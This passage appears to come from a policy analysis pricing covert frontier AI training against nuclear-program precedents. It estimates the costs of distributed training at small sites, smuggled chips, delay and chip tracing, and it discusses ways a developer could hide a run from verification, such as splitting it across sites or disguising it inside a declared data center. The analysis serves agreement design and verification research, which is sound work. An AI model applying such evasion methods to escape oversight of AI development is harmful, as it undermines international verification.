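If a developer could openly build a cluster and train one model on it for $1 billion, the Office of Technology Assessment's cost multiplier of 10 to 50 for larger clandestine programs would put a hidden version at $10–50 billion. At the upper end, the hidden project would cost more than building Stargate Abilene openly.

The calculation is quick, but it includes the cost of Iraq's ambition and inexperience in the AI estimate. The AI developer in the example wants to secretly train the same model it would have trained openly, and it has no reason to try five ways of making chips, as Iraq did with uranium enrichment.

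The answer also depends on which country the multiplier comes from. South Africa's official total was 0.9 to 3.5 times the cost of the minimal program, which would put the hidden AI project at $0.9–3.5 billion. Combining South Africa's figures with Iraq's gives a range of $0.9 billion to $50 billion, which is too wide to be useful. Someone who relied on the high Iraqi end when designing an agreement would probably overestimate how much expense alone deters cheating.

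### What training at many sites costs

Pricing each form of cost separately takes more work, but it leaves Iraq's ambition out of the answer. For AI, the most distinctive cost is the computing power lost when a run is spread over several sites. Rahman modeled the remaining efficiency as a product:

efficiency = synchronization × compression × divergence

The synchronization factor reflects how far the copies drift apart between updates, which wastes 2 to 10 percent of the compute in the cases Rahman modeled. Compressing the updates for slow connections loses about 1 percent. The largest loss usually comes from divergence, because averaging many copies that have learned from different data is less effective than training one copy. This factor ranges from 0.90 to 0.15. The largest runs require a fourth factor for splitting a single copy of the model between sites.

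A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on ordinary internet connections has an overall efficiency of about 0.37, so the developer needs about 2.7 times as many chips as with a centralized cluster, and Rahman estimated that the hardware would cost roughly three times as much. This overhead varies, however. The next table uses Rahman's hardware prices for runs lasting up to two years at very small sites. The last column assumes that a centralized cluster costs about $10 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, as the threefold figure implies, and that this cost rises in proportion to compute.

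| Size of run | Distributed hardware cost | Approximate multiple of centralized cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $31 million | 3 |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | $91 million | 4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) | $441 million | 11 |
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) | $2.3 billion | 34 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | 37 |

A tenfold increase in the size of the run thus raises the hardware cost more than a hundredfold. Rahman noted that the cost would rise much less with larger sites, but larger sites are easier to find. A state that split a centrifuge plant faced the same trade-off, but splitting probably added only about 10 percent to the construction cost.

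The resulting model may also be worse. Small sites have too little memory for the best size of model, so the developer trains a smaller one for longer. Rahman estimated that a distributed run of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model as good as an ideal run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The premium for an equally good model is therefore somewhat higher than the threefold cost suggests. This adjustment is probably too large for modest cases, since developers often choose smaller models anyway to make them cheaper to use.

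These estimates extend well beyond the experiments behind them. The main efficiency factors come from tests with at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Rahman applied them to as many as 250 times more copies. One later run, Covenant-72B, did better than several of the assumptions behind these estimates, but it used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-5's estimated compute.

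### What smuggled chips cost

American export controls have created a black market in AI chips in China, and its prices are much better documented than those of the nuclear smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimated that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In the two cases for which it listed both prices, the goods sold for about 1.3 and 2.1 times the manufacturer's price.

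The markup changes quickly. In July 2025, DIGITIMES reported a markup of 50 percent for racks of Nvidia's B200 chips. Late that year, a server with the newer B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States, according to Benzinga, a markup of about 14 percent. By April 2026, the price had reached about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China and about $550,000 in the United States, a markup of about 80 percent. Reuters reporters Pan, Mo and Chen attributed the rise in China to a crackdown on smuggling and to strong demand.

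TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, citing the Financial Times, gave an American price of only about $400,000, which makes the Chinese price 2.75 times as high. The two estimates differ partly because they use different American prices.

A buyer could also settle for older chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese developers with access to Nvidia's H200 could match top American clusters for about 50 percent more. A buyer with that option would be unlikely to pay 2.75 times the normal price for the newest chips. The buyer would therefore face either the extra cost of older chips or the smuggler's markup, and multiplying them would count the same obstacle twice.

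Most of this markup isn't a cost of secrecy under the definition used for the nuclear programs. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI noted, so a Chinese company that buys them is getting around an embargo, not hiding from its own government. An announced project in China would pay the same prices. No source reports how much more a hidden project would pay. An international agreement that restricted chip sales everywhere could create a new markup for secret buyers, but today's Chinese prices are only a rough guide to it.

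### What the smaller sites add

Computing equipment accounts for the large majority of a data center's capital cost, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so differences in land and labor costs have little effect on the total. The example below assumes that $800 million of the open project's $1 billion cost is for equipment and $200 million is for buildings, power and staff.

At Rahman's prices, $800 million buys about 16,000 H100s with their servers and network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 chips, so these would draw roughly 21 megawatts. That is somewhat more than a calutron plant would need to produce material for about one bomb a year, and hundreds of times what a centrifuge plant of similar output would need. In four and a half months the chips could complete about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly twice the estimate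 for GPT-5.

No source gives a scaling exponent for small data centers. With the usual engineering value of 0.7, splitting the buildings among two, four or ten sites would multiply their cost by about 1.2, 1.5 or 2. These figures may be too high, because much of a data center consists of rows of identical machines, which should scale more like centrifuges than like chemical tanks. But each site would need its own technicians, and splitting the project would mean more equipment orders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) pointed out that data centers use many specialized components besides chips, and that their suppliers' records could help reveal hidden sites.

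### Combining the costs

The three inputs combine as follows:

covert cost = extra chips × ($800 million × equipment price + $200 million × building cost)

"Extra chips" is the number of chips the hidden run needs divided by the number the open run needs. This ratio multiplies both parts of the formula because additional chips also need space and power. Its low value, 1.3, is close to Rahman's estimate for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and its high value, 3, is the threefold cost at 10²⁵. The middle value, 2, is about halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The other two terms are multiples of ordinary cost. The equipment prices are the three markups for B300 servers.

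| Input | Low | Middle | High | Covert cost if only this input changes from the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chips for distributed training | 1.3 | 2 | 3 | $2.3–5.2 billion |
| Equipment price | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.75 | $2.4–5.0 billion |
| Building cost at smaller sites | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | $3.4–3.7 billion |
| **Covert cost** | **$1.5 billion** | **$3.5 billion** | **$7.8 billion** | |
| **Covert cost at ordinary chip prices** | **$1.4 billion** | **$2.2 billion** | **$3.6 billion** | |

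Hiding the $1 billion project would therefore cost an extra $0.5–6.8 billion. Without the smuggler's markup, which mostly reflects the embargo, the extra cost falls to $0.4–2.6 billion, a premium of roughly 35 to 260 percent. Both ranges are below $10 billion, the low end of the estimate based on Iraq's program.

Distributed training and the chip price have almost equal effects within these ranges. But the range for distributed training is less certain, because the example is larger than any run Rahman modeled and has less time to finish. The high value of 3 would hold only if the sites were large enough to avoid the steep rise in overhead. With the multiple of 37 that Rahman's prices imply at 10²⁶ FLOP, the middle case would cost about $64 billion. That is above even the Iraqi range, but because of the overhead of distributed training, which Iraq didn't face. At the other extreme, a developer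 that could hide the whole cluster at one site would need no extra chips. The size of the largest site that can stay hidden therefore affects the estimate more than any price does.

Estimates of how hard it is to hide a facility of that size are vague. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) said that a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents is difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of that size, or of 10,000, with full confidence. The example's 16,000 chips fall between those two sizes.

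The total leaves out several costs, including cover activities and mistakes that go uncorrected because staff cannot talk to one another, for which there are no AI figures. Recruitment could also be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counted hundreds to thousands of people with the skills for leading AI or chip work, and Scher thought tens of thousands was a reasonable estimate for the number of researchers. Either group is small enough for colleagues to notice if many of its members disappear into secret work. The total also leaves out the risk of failure. If secrecy halved the project's chance of success, the middle case would cost $7 billion per success instead of $3.5 billion, but the nuclear record does not give the actual probability.

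### Converting money into months

Delay makes a particular level of AI capability cheaper to reach, because chips and training methods improve, but a developer that wants to keep up with the leaders falls further behind every month. Iraq faced much less of this problem, since it would still have had a nuclear weapon if it had finished five years late.

Rahman used current estimates for both effects. The computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together they cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Spending on the largest runs also grows 3.5-fold a year, so the frontier, measured in compute adjusted for better algorithms, advances about 14-fold a year (1.37 × 3 × 3.5).

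These rates allow an analyst to express the premium as time. A hidden project with a budget of only $1 billion could wait until the cost of matching the original open project had fallen to that amount:

months of delay = 12 × ln(covert cost ÷ open cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

For the middle case, this is 12 × ln(3.5) ÷ ln(4.1), or about 11 months. By then, the leading developers would be about tenfold ahead of the hidden project.

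An agreement that restricted AI would presumably slow both rates. For a strict agreement, Rahman assumed yearly growth of 6 percent for hardware, 50 percent for algorithms and 3 percent for spending. The table compares the two situations.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of finishing on the same date | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Delay on a $1 billion budget at current rates | 3 months | 11 months | 17 months |
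| Frontier's lead by then | 2-fold | 10-fold | 48-fold |
| Delay on a $1 billion budget under a strict agreement | 10 months | 32 months | 53 months |
| Frontier's lead by then | 1.5-fold | 4-fold | 9-fold |

When progress is slower, the hidden project has to wait much longer but falls less far behind during the wait. If the agreement completely stopped progress at the frontier, the hidden project would eventually catch up, and the delay would measure how much time the agreement had gained.

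A hidden developer would either spend the extra money or wait the extra months, so the two shouldn't be added together. At ordinary chip prices, the delay in the middle case at current rates falls from 11 months to about 7. These delays all assume that the developer learns about new algorithms as soon as they appear. If it learned of none, only cheaper chips would help, and the wait in the middle case would be about four years at the current rate of hardware improvement. Research restrictions could therefore make hidden training more expensive, even though the research is hard to detect. Scher informally guessed that an agreement would cut work on leading AI systems to 1–10 percent of its previous level, but called the figure speculative.

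A developer might instead use the original number of chips and train for longer. With half the efficiency, a run of four and a half months would take nine. At current rates of progress that is longer than any run should last, because a developer who started later with better chips, better methods and more money would finish ahead. The limit is the inverse of the combined growth rates:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.375 years, or 4.5 months

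Under the strict agreement, the same formula gives about two years, so a hidden developer would have much more time to make up for inefficient hardware. But Rahman expected the cumulative chance of detection to rise with the length of a run, which would give developers a reason to choose shorter ones.

None of these figures includes the time that secrecy could add to construction. Stargate Abilene takes around two years to build openly, and no source reports how much longer a hidden site would take. The Carnegie Endowment calculated that a one-year delay would cost an American data center more than doubled electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on servers. Commercial operators presumably lose revenue during a delay, but a secret project without customers would not, so these comparisons may overstate what a delay would cost it.

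### Using the nuclear cases as a starting range

The nuclear evidence can still inform an estimate for hidden AI training, but it can't settle the answer. After removing the effects of output, methods and inexperience, Iraq's covert cost was 2.4 times the open cost in the middle case and 11 times in the high case. South Africa's accounts suggested a ratio of 1.14 or less, or up to 1.5 if secrecy dictated the design of its bomb. A cautious analyst might therefore start with a range of 1 to 11, leaving out the Iraqi case in which secrecy appeared to save money.

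The AI calculation at ordinary chip prices gives a range of 1.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 2.2. If this range and the nuclear one are both treated as 90 percent ranges, combining them on a logarithmic scale, with more weight on the narrower one, gives about 1.5 to 3.7, with a central value of 2.3. The nuclear cases therefore barely change the AI estimate.

The nuclear cases matter more if the AI inputs are less reliable than they look. If the AI range has only an even chance of containing the true ratio, the two sources receive about equal weight, and the combined range widens to 1.2–6.3, with a central value of 2.7. This second version is easier to defend because Rahman's model extends so far beyond its experiments.

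The starting range is itself a judgment, since nearly all the data behind it come from two countries. It is mainly useful as a reminder that effects of secrecy nobody has itemized, such as confusion and repeated work, could push the true figure above the sum of the known parts.

### Chips that someone else makes

An AI developer buys chips that already work, so it avoids the long research that made enrichment expensive for newcomers. It also avoids the problem Iraq had with its calutrons, which ran at a fraction of their design capacity. The factor of 2 for inexperience in the Iraqi calculation should be close to 1 for a company that has trained large models before. The factor could be higher for distributed training, which nobody has carried out at the scale of a leading model.

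But a hidden AI project that buys its chips depends on a supply that other people can count. *How to Catch a GPU* traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, and estimated that further tracing would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, however much its owner is willing to pay. South Africa mined its own uranium, so foreign governments could not limit its program in this way.

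The limited supply of smuggled chips matters more as projects grow. In the high case, the example project would need about 48,000 H100s, or 7 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. A hidden cluster with three times the number of chips that Colossus's $7 billion could buy would need more than 400,000, or over 60 percent of that estimate. An order of that size would drive up the black-market price, so an analyst cannot apply a markup observed in small deals to the whole purchase. Past some point, more money would not buy more chips, and the premium would have no finite value.

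### Chips that lose value

Iraq could store a magnet for years without losing much, but a chip becomes less valuable as better ones appear. Computing power per dollar rises 1.37-fold a year, so the price of a given amount falls by 27 percent a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected a similar decline in the full cost of owning one H100-equivalent, from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027.

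Waiting is therefore expensive once the developer has bought its chips. In the middle case, the hidden project owns equipment that would cost $1.6 billion at ordinary prices. If that equipment stood idle for six months while the developer waited for buildings or a last shipment, it would lose about $230 million in value, nearly a quarter of the open project's budget. A developer could avoid this loss by delaying its purchases, but smuggled goods may not arrive on schedule.

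Scarcity can reverse the decline. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware), also citing the Financial Times, reported that the price of servers with the five-year-old A100 chip had roughly tripled in China, to as much as $82,000. A hidden project that already owned such chips would have had an unrealized gain. A strict international agreement might have a similar effect if it reduced the supply of new chips but not the demand for them.

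### Chips that other customers want

AI chips also have a large civilian market, which can affect the cost of a hidden training run more than any smuggler's markup. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that building a cluster typically costs about ten times as much as one leading training run on it. A company that trains openly needs to charge only about a tenth of the cluster's cost to the run, because it uses the chips for other work before and afterwards. If a hidden developer had to buy the cluster and could use it only once, a run that cost $1 billion in the open would cost about $10 billion before any other expense of secrecy.

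This tenfold increase happens to equal the lower end of the Iraqi range, but it comes from losing the use of equipment rather than building more. It would be much smaller if the developer trained several secret models on the cluster or sold the chips afterwards. The earlier example avoided the problem by counting the full cost of the cluster in the open run too. This is reasonable for a project with one purpose, but it would understate the premium for a company that normally shares its chips among many customers.

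Civilian demand also gives idle chips a rental value. Benzinga reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month in China for a B300 server priced at about 7 million yuan. At that rate, a year's rent is about a third of the purchase price. An open project also gives up rent during training, so the premium should include only the rent on the extra chips.

A developer might also use a declared data center and hide only the purpose of the training run, much as Israel disguised the purpose of Dimona. It would then need no smuggled chips or additional sites, and most of the costs in the worked example would disappear. Scher's list therefore includes ways to check how declared chips are used, as well as ways to find undeclared ones.
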